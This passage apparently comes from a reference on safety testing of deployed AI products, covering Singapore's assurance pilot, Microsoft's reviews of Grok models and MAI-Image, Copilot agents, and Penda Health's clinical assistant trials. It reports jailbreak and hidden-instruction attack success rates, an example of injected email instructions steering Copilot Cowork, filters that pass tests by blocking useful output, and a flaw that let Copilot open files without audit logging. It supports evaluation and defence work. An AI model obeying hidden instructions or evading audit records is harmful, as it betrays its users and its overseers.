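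Deployers also influenced what the tests looked for, since each deployer in the pilot decided which risks mattered most. For AskMax, Guardrails AI adjusted its LLM judges over three or four rounds until they matched criteria discussed with the airport. Testers need such advice to understand the product, but it also gives the deployer a say in what counts as a failure. Testing firms also have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with deployers, because the Sandbox offers the firms introductions to potential customers.

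Cutting the tester off from the deployer would deprive the tester of useful information about how the product works. SoftServe could not have checked each step of the hospital's product without seeing the product's intermediate output. Advai improved its attacks on CheckMate, a fact-checking product, by using its knowledge of how the product passed work from one step to the next.

AIDX did not have such access when it tested AGILTrust, a product that helps analysts study misinformation. It ran the same tests with two sets of filters, one from Amazon and one from Virtue AI. AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* reports that the product sometimes refused a request or returned an empty analysis, and that AIDX could not always tell whether the model, the application or the filter was responsible. AIDX scored each set of filters by the share of test cases in which it found none of the defined faults.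 An empty analysis contains no biased language, so a set of filters could score well by preventing the product from doing its job. The Foundation did not publish the scores for either set.

The objection is therefore strongest for the choice of risks to test and the publication of results, because the deployer can control both. It is weaker for the testing itself, because the deployer's help often lets the tester find more. Participants in the pilot wanted a scheme to accredit testing firms. Accreditation could assure customers that a firm was competent, but it would not by itself stop a deployer from leaving age out of a bias test or keeping a bad result private.

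### The cost, and who should bear it

Many of the pilot's tests took a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Three cases with published figures took longer.

| Test | Tester's time | Deployer's time |
|---|---|---|
| AskMax, PRISM Eval's part | About 50 hours | About 50 hours, plus about a week for the chatbot's developer |
| JobStreet | 40 workdays | 4 workdays |
| AGILTrust | 29 days | 18 days |

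The testers spent 40 workdays on JobStreet, including 10 understanding the feature and the form of its input, two agreeing on the industries, three creating the candidates, 15 preparing the test sets and 10 analysing the results and drafting the report. SEEK spent two days on the test environment and two on code to simulate use of its website. Both sides also paid for computing.

Those 44 workdays went into testing one feature in three industries. A later test could reuse much of the material, so it should take less work, but the effort may still deter small companies. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained that the cost and complexity of testing are "too much headache" for organisations without large security budgets or deep expertise in language models.

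These costs relate to Goh and colleagues' worry that product tests may shift the burden of evaluation away from developers. If a thousand companies build on the same model and each pays to check it for hate speech, they repeat work that the developer could have done once. Both of AIDX's tests used a library of general prompts on subjects such as drug crime, weapons and abuse. A company that has already paid for the model may reasonably question why it should also pay for testing with these prompts.

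For other risks, the objection is weaker. Only a test of JobStreet's own feature could show whether it treats two equally qualified candidates alike. Even for general risks, deployers need to repeat some tests, because Bloomberg's experiments showed that attaching documents can undo a model's good results. Developers could reduce this work by publishing their test cases and results for each type of harm. A deployer could then rerun a sample on its product and investigate only the types of harm where the results had changed. IMDA already suggests that companies consider the developer's results when judging how likely a risk is.

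It would be more worrying if developers tested less because they expected deployers to do the work. The Singapore cases contain no evidence that this has happened, but they do show a gap that deployers' tests would leave. AIDX checked whether products complied with requests about weapons, but neither AIDX nor GovTech described measuring how much expert help the underlying model could give someone trying to build a weapon.

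### Choosing a pass mark

PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps needed to get an undesirable reply from AskMax, but no industry standard sets how many are enough for a public chatbot. It also compared AskMax with models on its own leaderboard. The Foundation cautioned that this comparison is limited because a chatbot with retrieval differs considerably from a model alone. In the end, Changi Airport Group interpreted the results against its own expectations of quality.

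Goh and colleagues suggested using a product's first results as a baseline and improving on them. This gives the team a target, but a bad product starts with a low baseline. In the Starter Kit of January 2026, IMDA recommends setting the pass mark before testing, so that nobody can move it after seeing the score. A company may still change it later for a good reason. For example, it might accept more errors after adding another safeguard, or fewer if the harm is worse than expected.

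The pass mark is part of a three-step method. The company first decides which of five risks matter for its product (inaccurate statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attacks) and sets a pass mark for each. It then tests the whole product and, where useful, its parts. Finally, it compares the results with the pass marks. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort where the risk is higher.

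In its July 2026 guidance, Singapore AISI adds that, to make a test realistic, testers should access the product the way its users do, with the same filters, tools and memory of earlier conversations. It also advises isolating the test from live systems so that, for instance, a simulated customer doesn't trigger a real refund.

Both bodies recommend little or no tolerance for some failures. IMDA's examples are illegal content, such as material that sexually exploits children, and high-stakes subjects such as self-harm. If the product fails even once on these prompts, the company has to fix the problem and test again. Zero failures is a sensible condition for launch, but IMDA accepts that unusual cases may still get through.

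For most other failures, the company can look for a suitable comparison. If the product takes over a task from employees, it should make no more mistakes than they did. This standard is practical if the company has, or can collect, records of its employees' mistakes. If the product replaces an older version, it should be at least as safe as that version. This comparison does not help with a first launch, and a dangerous product would pass if it were slightly safer than the version before it.

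IMDA also recommends that the product be at least as safe as its underlying model. Bloomberg's results suggest that this standard could be hard to meet for products with retrieval. It is also incomplete, because some risks arise only in the product, such as misstating a refund policy or leaking customer records.

Litmus is a testing service that GovTech runs for government agencies. By default, a chatbot passes if 95% of its replies to 1,600 prompts are safe, although agencies can change the threshold. The reasoning is that most people won't attack a chatbot persistently and that no product can resist every attack. A chatbot could still pass with 80 unsafe replies, so a single failure on a high-stakes subject, such as giving harmful medical advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

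A 95% pass mark is also less reliable on a small test. With 40 prompts on a narrow topic, a product can fail two and still pass. A product that fails on 10% of prompts in the long run would pass about 22% of such tests, and one that fails on 4% would be rejected by about 21% of them. With 200 prompts, the product with the 10% failure rate would pass about 1% of tests. A company that wants a reliable decision needs to choose the test size as well as the pass mark.

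IMDA and Singapore AISI also suggest comparing a product with similar ones, but this is difficult for now. Singapore AISI points out that results depend heavily on context and that testers have no shared standard for reporting them. Participants in the pilot wanted standards under which two firms testing the same product would reach the same result. Even with such standards, a company could not compare its product with those in the Sandbox unless their deployers agreed to publish the scores.

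## Microsoft's reviews of Grok and of its own image model, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Microsoft published its finding that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that Microsoft had just begun to sell, was "less aligned" than the other models it sold directly through its Azure cloud, meaning that it was more likely to produce harmful content and did worse on safety and jailbreak tests.

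Microsoft hosted Grok and could test it with Azure's filters, but not with the documents, tools and system prompts that customers would add later. Its review therefore fell between a model-level and a product-level review. Microsoft developed, hosted and deployed its own image generator, MAI-Image, so it could test and change every part.

### Grok 4 on Azure

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, just after its chatbot had praised Hitler on the social network X. The posts set off "alarm bells" inside Microsoft, which was preparing to offer Grok 4 to Azure customers, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, a story first published by *The Verge*. The chatbot wrote them before Grok 4 came out, so they were not direct evidence about the new model, but they gave Microsoft a good reason to examine it.

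Microsoft's red team attacked Grok 4 throughout July. One unnamed source called some of the early reports "very ugly", according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). This is weak evidence, because a red team's job is to find ugly results, and the source did not describe the attacks or how often they worked. Microsoft's release plan is more informative. The company usually puts OpenAI's new models on Azure the day they are released, but it planned to offer Grok 4 first as a private preview for a handful of customers.

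Customers had no safety results from xAI at this stage. On 17 July, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had launched the model without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish. xAI's card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August. For several weeks, Microsoft was testing a model whose developer had published almost nothing about its safety, though xAI may have given Microsoft some results privately.

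In September Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Azure customers, Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. Microsoft wrote in its launch post that it had worked with xAI for a month on responsible design and had put the model through safety tests. Microsoft's filter service, Azure AI Content Safety, was on by default. The post included a warning that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model", but not the test results, which Microsoft left to the model's page in the Azure catalogue.

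That page, Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), contains the "less aligned" finding. Microsoft also said that Grok 4 might be more likely than other models to produce explicit content. It advised customers to put safety instructions in the system prompt, use the filters and test their own products before launch, because the model might cause harms that the filters did not cover.

The finding is credible partly because it could reduce Microsoft's sales. But it also protects Microsoft, since a customer whose assistant insults someone cannot easily claim it was not warned. The effect of the month of joint work is less clear, because Microsoft did not publish a comparison between the model its red team attacked in July and the one it sold in September. The model may have become safer, or Microsoft may have decided that filters and a warning were enough.

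### From advice to requirements

Microsoft did not declare Grok 4 "generally available", its label for a service ready for production use, until 27 February 2026. It announced this in Moneypenny's *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (2026), a post on the blog of Foundry, the Azure service that companies use to choose and run models. In the same post, Microsoft introduced Grok 4.1 Fast and warned that it might also carry more risk than other models on Azure. This time Microsoft added its own safety prompt, which customers could not switch off.

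Microsoft is blunter on its catalogue page for one version of that model, *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, which it calls "less safe" than the other models it evaluated and sells directly. It cites hateful, sexual and violent content, the glorification of self-harm, and a higher risk of successful jailbreaks. Microsoft requires customers to use both safety instructions and filters, which it had only advised for Grok 4, and concedes that these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

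Grok 4.20 followed in April. Moneypenny's *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry* (2026), which announced the model, invited customers to evaluate it and apply their own safety policies but did not mention a safety finding. A version of the catalogue page last updated in May, Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026), reports a safety finding but names Grok 4.1 as the model tested. Customers reading that version could not tell whether Microsoft had obtained the same result for Grok 4.20 or copied the warning from the previous page.

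Microsoft's *grok-4.3*, which covers the next model, names the right version. It repeats the "less safe" finding, the two required safeguards and the admission that those safeguards will probably leave some risks. It also refers customers to a chart showing "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" than for other models.

The warning was missing when Grok 4.6 arrived in late August 2026. Microsoft's catalogue page at that time, *grok-4.6*, contained neither a safety finding nor a requirement to use filters. The launch announcement, which survives as a repost by Argon Systems titled *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*, also contained neither. Grok 4.6 may have done better in Microsoft's tests, or Microsoft may not have finished writing up the results for a model still in preview, so the missing warning is not evidence of a good result.

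The two kinds of safeguard also differ in how easily a customer can bypass them. Microsoft controls the locked prompt on Grok 4.1 Fast, so it stays in place even if a customer forgets about safety. A requirement to write safety instructions depends on the customer writing good ones, and Microsoft does not explain on these pages how it checks them.

### Why xAI's results look better

xAI's model cards give a much more favourable picture of how Grok responds to harmful requests in a chat. The table combines results from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Each figure is the share of tests that the model failed, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

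| xAI's test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Grok 4.20, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in a chat | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Malicious tasks for an agent with tools | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Malicious instructions hidden in an agent's material | 2% | 5% | 33% |

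The increase from 0% to 7% between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 does not mean the model became less safe. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that the results in its earlier cards covered only the English prompts, although it had described the test set as covering six languages. The lower rates with a jailbreak also look odd, but they may be counted differently. xAI describes that test as measuring whether a jailbreak gets the model to answer requests it would otherwise have refused.

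Even with these corrections, xAI's finding that Grok answers almost no harmful requests seems hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that it was less safe than its competitors. One explanation is that the companies meant different things by "harmful". xAI tested Grok 4 with requests that showed a clear intent to commit a crime. Its policy told the model to refuse help with activities such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud and hacking. Microsoft also looked for hateful, sexual and violent content, much of which is legal.

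A model's failure rate can depend heavily on which requests the rule says it should refuse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test contains 500 requests for help with an obvious crime and 500 requests for hateful jokes, gory stories or explicit scenes that break no law. If the model answers two of the first 500 and 150 of the second, its failure rate is 0.4% under a rule that covers only crime and 15.2% under a rule that covers all 1,000 requests. Both figures are correct, but a company building a homework assistant needs the 15.2% figure.

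The companies may also have tested different configurations. xAI put its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks in Grok 4's system prompt, and reported that this greatly reduced the number of harmful requests the model answered. It did not publish how often the model answered such requests without the prompt. Azure customers write their own system prompts, so if Microsoft tested Grok 4 without xAI's instructions, it tested a version closer to what those customers would receive. Microsoft did not specify the configuration in its written finding.

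The measured failure rate also depends on which attacks are used. For the later Grok 4.6, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a failure rate of 0.04% against xAI's standard collection of jailbreaks and 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public test. A developer's own collection is useful for tracking progress, but the model may do well on it partly because the developer has worked on those weaknesses. Microsoft could therefore find many more successful jailbreaks by using attacks that xAI had not prepared for.

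Finally, Microsoft's finding compares Grok with other models, so a model that fails 1% of tests counts as less safe than one that fails 0.1%, although both pass nearly all of them. The comparison group also changes whenever Microsoft adds or removes a model, so Grok could fall behind without becoming less safe itself. Microsoft also directs customers to safety benchmarks, which are more useful than the label "less safe" for deciding how many extra safeguards a product needs.

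Some of xAI's own results support Microsoft's caution. Grok 4.20 refused almost everything in the chat tests, but as an agent it carried out 30% of malicious tasks, and hidden instructions succeeded against it in a third of tests. In a separate audit with longer, more realistic scenarios, xAI found that the model cooperated with misuse in 14% of chats. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate rose to 32%, while Grok 4 scored 16% in the same test. xAI attributed the increase to the model getting better at following system prompts.

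This matters for a host because Azure's customers write system prompts. A model that follows them closely will probably obey both good safety instructions and bad instructions more reliably. A customer could also weaken Grok's safeguards by accident. For example, a games company might tell its assistant never to break character without considering what happens when a player asks the character for something dangerous.

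xAI's tests have since become broader. For Grok 4.6, the company included requests whose harmful intent ranges from obvious to well hidden, and the model complied with 0.93% of them. In its self-harm test, the model now also fails if it refuses without directing the user to help, which addresses a weakness in GovTech's simpler rule that any refusal was safe. But xAI adds some of its filters only on certain "deployment surfaces". A company that gets Grok from another host cannot assume that these results apply to its product.

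Microsoft and xAI could settle much of the disagreement by jointly sending the same requests to Grok twice, once with xAI's production safeguards and once with Azure's, and grading every reply under both companies' rules. If Grok failed mainly under Microsoft's rules, the companies would be disagreeing about what a model should refuse. If it failed mainly with Azure's safeguards, customers would need better filters or prompts.

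### Models that Microsoft hosts but does not evaluate

In documentation available in April 2026, Microsoft stated that it had evaluated the models in its Foundry catalogue that Azure sells directly, but not the others. It named Anthropic's models and open models from the Hugging Face library as examples of those it had not evaluated. It advised customers to test their own applications whichever kind of model they used.

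Anthropic's model Claude became generally available on Foundry on 29 June 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). In the announcement, Microsoft promised customers "Azure-native controls". These cover areas such as login, billing, networking and data, and a buyer could easily mistake them for a safety review. General availability alone does not imply that Microsoft has changed its policy since April, though it may have. In its guide to partner and community models, Microsoft calls the models it does not sell directly "Non-Microsoft Products".

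Microsoft therefore chooses which models to evaluate on Azure by how it sells them, regardless of their risk. Claude is still tested, since Anthropic publishes its own safety reports. But the policy makes the catalogue misleading for anyone who compares warnings. Grok 4.3 has a warning because Microsoft tested it and disliked the results, while a model sold by another company may have none because Microsoft did not test it.

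The policy covers models that customers rent. Microsoft reviews its own applications separately, and some of those use other developers' models.

### MAI-Image, from the raw model to Bing

Microsoft launched MAI-Image-1, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, in autumn 2025, and followed it with MAI-Image-2 in spring 2026. Customers can use MAI-Image-2 through Foundry, and Microsoft has built it into Bing Image Creator. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company tested the models at each stage, with a focus on explicit violence, nudity and child safety.

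Teams first removed images of explicit violence and child sexual abuse from the training data, so that the models would be less likely to learn to produce realistic versions. Microsoft could not do this for Grok, because xAI had trained it before Microsoft received it.

The team then tested MAI-Image-1 without filters. Hostile prompts, especially those with coded messages or unusual phrasing, could get it to produce what Microsoft calls a limited set of harmful images. The team next switched on filters that checked both the prompt and the image. Another component rewrote users' prompts into a form the model handled better, which also reduced risk.

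With the filters on, the team ran its internal collection of hostile prompts. It found a small number of images that needed a closer look, most mild or ambiguous, and added more detectors. It then ran a public benchmark. The improved filters blocked more images, and Microsoft considered the remaining cases highly ambiguous or not unsafe.

The last test concerned children who appear in a picture when the user didn't ask for them. If a user requests "people jumping on a trampoline", the model may well draw children. Nothing in that prompt would trigger a filter, so only a check of the finished picture can catch a problem, and that check has to estimate the ages of generated people. Microsoft made the setting stricter, which reduced how often children appeared but also blocked some harmless pictures.

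Microsoft judged these false refusals acceptable because the possible harm was so serious. That is reasonable, but Microsoft did not publish the share of harmless requests blocked before or after the change. Without those figures, we can't tell whether a parent making a birthday invitation would have one request in 1,000 refused, or one in ten. The right setting may also differ between products, since people using a school tool need pictures of children far more often than people using a kitchen design tool.

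For MAI-Image-2, the team kept the same basic safeguards and inspected more than 2,000 generated images by hand. It found very few potentially harmful images, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, and saw no pattern in them. Microsoft concluded that the risk was low and similar to that of the first model.

It also reported that the safeguards had blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, but did not give the number of attempts. By the 3/*n* rule, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3% if there were 100 attempts, but only 0.03% if there were 10,000.

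Microsoft tested the model further when it put it on Foundry and into Bing. A central evaluation before the Foundry preview led to additional filters and stricter treatment of images of children. In consumer products such as Bing Image Creator, Microsoft added instructions that steer the model towards a cautious picture in doubtful cases, where a filter would block the request. It also used automated judges to examine the finished images, and gave users guidance on writing prompts and reporting harmful pictures. A company that takes the model from Foundry has to design these product-level safeguards itself.

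The sequence is sensible, but the published results don't show how much each safeguard helped, because the team changed the test prompts as well as the safeguards between stages. Using the same prompts at every stage would have shown each safeguard's effect and revealed any filters that block harmless requests without catching anything new.

Microsoft also described its own models more gently than xAI's. It compared Grok with other companies' models and published the unfavourable result, but it compared MAI-Image-2 with its own MAI-Image-1 and mentioned no outside testers for either image model. The image models may deserve the kinder description, but readers have to rely on the developer's own account, as they do with xAI's model cards.

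### Copilot Health and Copilot Cowork

Two other reviews in the same report concern risks that come mainly from how people use a product. Copilot Health answers medical questions and can draw on a user's health records and wearable data. Microsoft worried that Copilot Health would rely on poor sources and that users would leave out important details. For example, a person who asks about calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. A reply about strained muscles could then be dangerous for that person, even if it was accurate in general.

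Copilot Health is supposed to ask follow-up questions. It also favours credible sources and shows answers written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. Before release, Microsoft ran automated tests designed with clinicians and asked members of the public and more than 250 clinicians to evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft opened Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States.

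That is a lot of expert attention, but Microsoft did not report how often Copilot Health asked for the missing detail, which would have been fairly easy to measure. Testers could tell simulated patients to withhold one important fact unless asked, then count how often it came up with and without the instruction to ask questions.

Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends emails, arranges meetings and does other tasks in a user's Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft's tests covered jailbreaks, harmful content, accuracy and malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The company reported "a higher degree of resistance" to these problems but didn't name the version or product it used for comparison. Cowork also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance, which makes sense for an office assistant, but a developer would have little reason to build that rule into a general model.

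Cowork's main safeguard is to ask the user before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission in the original instructions. This exception makes the product more convenient, but it also creates a case that needs testing. An employee may tell Cowork to answer everyone who wrote about a meeting, and Cowork may then open a message that contains hidden instructions. The employee has approved the replies but not what the attacker wants them to contain. Cowork flags suspected attacks and can use only the data the employee can already see, though for a senior manager that may include a great deal.

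Microsoft offered Cowork to an early group in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. A staged release can reveal problems that the company's testers missed, as the Bing preview did in 2023.

### What nearly 2,500 reviews involve

The 2026 report describes its headline number of nearly 2,500 in several ways. In one place it is the number of reviews Microsoft conducted of generative AI products and features before release. In another it is the number of cases employees submitted "to receive guidance from experts". These could be the same process, but advising a team does not necessarily involve examining its product.

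The number is about ten per working day. Microsoft handles this volume by asking employees a few factual questions and automatically sending them the requirements that fit their answers. This is sensible if most cases are small changes to existing features, but a wrong answer could subject a risky product to lighter requirements. Microsoft wrote that it had added quality checks.

Microsoft counted more than 450 closer reviews, called Sensitive Use reviews, in the same year for systems that could seriously affect people's opportunities, safety or rights. Copilot Health and Copilot Cowork both went through one. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The periods only partly overlap, and one operation may cover several products, but judging by these numbers, most of the 2,500 cases probably did not involve a central red team.

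These counts don't show whether the reviews made products safer. More useful numbers would include how many releases Microsoft delayed, changed or cancelled after a review, and how defect rates changed when teams added safeguards. The report gives almost none of these rates. Microsoft can produce them, since it published before-and-after results for the demonstration banking assistant it tested with ASSERT that summer.

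Microsoft has reasons to keep some figures private. Attackers could use a precise failure rate for one kind of attack to decide where to concentrate, and newspapers would probably compare rates from tests that were not comparable. But Microsoft could publish the rates of nudity in a fixed test before and after a filter was added, without publishing the prompts.

Reports from outside the company provide another check on the reviews. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one, researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Microsoft searched 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the fault. A test of the underlying model could not have found the fault, which was in how the product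 recorded access to files.

### The Deployer Chapter

Microsoft also uses AI applications that other companies built. In 2026 it rewrote its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, and added a Deployer Chapter for these applications. The chapter covers applications that Microsoft gives to its employees and those it offers to the public through a Microsoft website or product.

Microsoft uses "deployer" more narrowly in its new Standard than this reference does. By this reference's definition, Microsoft was the deployer of OpenAI's model when it built that model into Bing Chat. Under the Standard, a product like Bing Chat would count as Microsoft's own application and fall under the Developer Chapter. The Deployer Chapter covers finished applications, such as a recruitment tool that Microsoft buys from a supplier.

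A team that wants to use such a tool starts with the supplier's documentation, including the tool's intended uses, limitations and likely misuse. It checks whether Microsoft prohibits the use or requires a Sensitive Use review. It then assesses how the tool could fail in Microsoft's setting, adds safeguards, and records the remaining risk and the reasons for going ahead. After launch, the team monitors the tool, keeps an incident plan and tells the supplier about problems where appropriate.

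These rules are sound for a customer that cannot inspect how the supplier built the product, but the team must still rely on the supplier's honesty at the first step. Grok 4 shows why the later assessment matters, because Microsoft's tests led to a warning that nobody could have predicted from xAI's near-zero failure rates.

The report contains no example of the chapter in use. Its four deployment cases, which include GitHub Copilot and a tool that answers licensing questions, all involve Microsoft's own technology. The cases also cover efficiency more than safety. Microsoft reports that its human resources teams handled 20% more enquiries with Copilot's help, but does not report how often Copilot's draft answers were wrong.

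## Tests in real use: Penda Health's clinics and the NIST pilot

A test with scripted requests or simulated users ends when the product replies. The harm or benefit comes later and depends on whether a person follows the reply, ignores it or fails to notice that it is wrong. Even a correct warning is useless if it arrives after the patient has gone home. Two projects tried to measure this part of a product's safety. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, recorded whether its staff acted on an AI assistant's warnings and asked patients afterwards how they felt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested each application in its pilot with scripts, hostile testers and ordinary users.

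### The first version of AI Consult

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who can diagnose and prescribe after three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 Penda gave its officers AI Consult, an assistant built on an OpenAI model. An officer who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, and the assistant commented on the notes.

Penda's own staff checked 100 randomly chosen cases and judged none of the advice unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 cases from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). The panel considered 37 of these a major concern.

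The difference is unlikely to be due to luck. At a rate of 7.8%, an audit of the 99 cases that Penda could assess would find nothing harmful only about once in 3,000 attempts. If only major concerns count, the chance of finding none rises to 8%, so the two groups may have used different thresholds for harm. The panel was also more independent than Penda's quality team, but not completely independent, because Penda recruited the panel's members and several of the researchers worked at Penda.

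Some of the assistant's mistakes occurred because it lacked local context. It interpreted "FGC", the officers' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also treated an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, though such a reading can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A developer would probably not find either fault by testing the model alone.

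The panel then compared each officer's notes before and after the advice. Officers changed nothing in 62% of cases. Harmful advice appeared in the final notes 58% of the time, while officers acted on helpful advice 22% of the time. These two percentages may not be comparable. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the major concerns and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a mistaken treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer "follows" that kind of advice by leaving the plan unchanged, but must change the plan to follow helpful advice.

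### Green, yellow and red

Officers used the first version in 47% of consultations that quarter. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that runs in the background. Whenever an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the product sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions that summarise local guidelines and describe the clinics. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red warning, for instance about missing vital signs, appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

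*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied this version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the officers in each clinic access to it. The comparison covered nearly 40,000 visits, handled by 57 officers with the tool and 49 without. Penda used February to familiarise officers with the tool and fix problems, and the main comparison began in March.

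To count errors, the researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and sent the notes to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians did not know the study involved an AI tool. They scored the history, the tests ordered, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table shows how much lower the error rates were among officers with AI Consult, with 95% confidence intervals.

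| | February | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 6.4% lower (17.1% lower to 5.6% higher) | 16.0% lower (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment errors | 4.3% lower (11.1% lower to 3.0% higher) | 12.7% lower (6.8% to 18.3%) |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The tool helped, but about half of visits still had a treatment error by the physicians' standard.

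The physicians often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.23 on whether a diagnosis was wrong and 0.22 on treatment. If these disagreements were random and equally common in both groups, they would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one.

A more serious concern is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompted officers to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. An officer who had always told patients when to come back, but only started writing it down during the study, would appear to have improved. Two of OpenAI's models also graded the visits, and their grades showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledged that the models may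 give better grades to notes that officers have already revised to address another OpenAI model's feedback.

### Getting officers to act on warnings

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last warning in any category was still red. AI Consult also ran silently for officers without access and recorded the warnings it would have shown them, so Penda could calculate the rate for both groups. In the first weeks it was 35–40% in both. Officers who could see the warnings were therefore resolving hardly more of the problems than officers who couldn't.

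Penda's staff observed every clinic and found that the warnings often came too late. The product had slowed down when many officers used it at once, which had not happened in testing before launch. Engineers reduced the average response time to under three seconds. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when it was awkward to change the prescription, so coaches taught them to write during the visit. Penda appointed an enthusiastic colleague in each clinic to help others, and told each officer how their rate compared with their peers'.

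The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Penda achieved the drop mainly by making the product faster and training staff, without changing the underlying model. A test of GPT-4o's medical knowledge would not have predicted the change, and a test of AI Consult with simulated officers would probably not have revealed the late warnings.

The comparison can't separate the effects of speed and coaching, because Penda introduced them at about the same time to everyone with access. Penda could have separated them by starting the coaching in some clinics a few weeks before others. The average also doesn't show that the officers with the highest rates got worse towards the end, despite the coaching.

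An officer can also clear a red warning by improving the note without improving the care. Somewhat reassuringly, the physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits left in red for diagnosis, compared with 21% of those left in green. But error rates for the choice of tests did not clearly differ between red and green (29% and 31%), and a third of visits with a green tick for treatment still contained a treatment error. A low left-in-red rate therefore shows that officers are responding to the tool, but not that the tool has caught every error.

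Small design choices also affected how officers responded. The first design had no green tick, so officers waited in case a warning was on its way. In one early test, acknowledging a red pop-up triggered another check of unfinished notes, which could produce another pop-up. Penda also relaxed its standard for a complete medical history, because the stricter one produced more red warnings than officers could reasonably act on. The looser standard probably made the product safer in use, since people who see too many warnings begin to ignore them.

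### What happened to the patients

Penda telephones patients eight days after a visit, but only about 39% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their answers may also not reflect the quality of care well, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones.

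Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them in the AI Consult group. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients died, one in each group, and the reviewers judged that correct use of AI Consult might have prevented both deaths. One was an infant with low oxygen. The tool had recommended oxygen in several red warnings, so a review of the model's output alone would have found no fault. But red warnings did not appear reliably that early in the study, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

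OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Most of the other researchers came from Penda. The study was therefore not independent of the developer or the deployer, and both had an interest in a good result. Random assignment and blinded ratings limited how far the two organisations could influence the error counts, but not their choice of what to measure or emphasise. To their credit, the researchers published the disagreements among physicians, the failure of the early rollout and the lack of a clear benefit to patients. In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, a commentary for the news site Devex, Okumu (2026) cited the different results of two studies of the tool as a reason for caution.

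### The randomised trial

A more independent trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers, however, held stock options in Penda.

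The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit or with none. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group. The Zimmerman clinic, for example,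 had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while Pipeline had 90 with it and 585 without.

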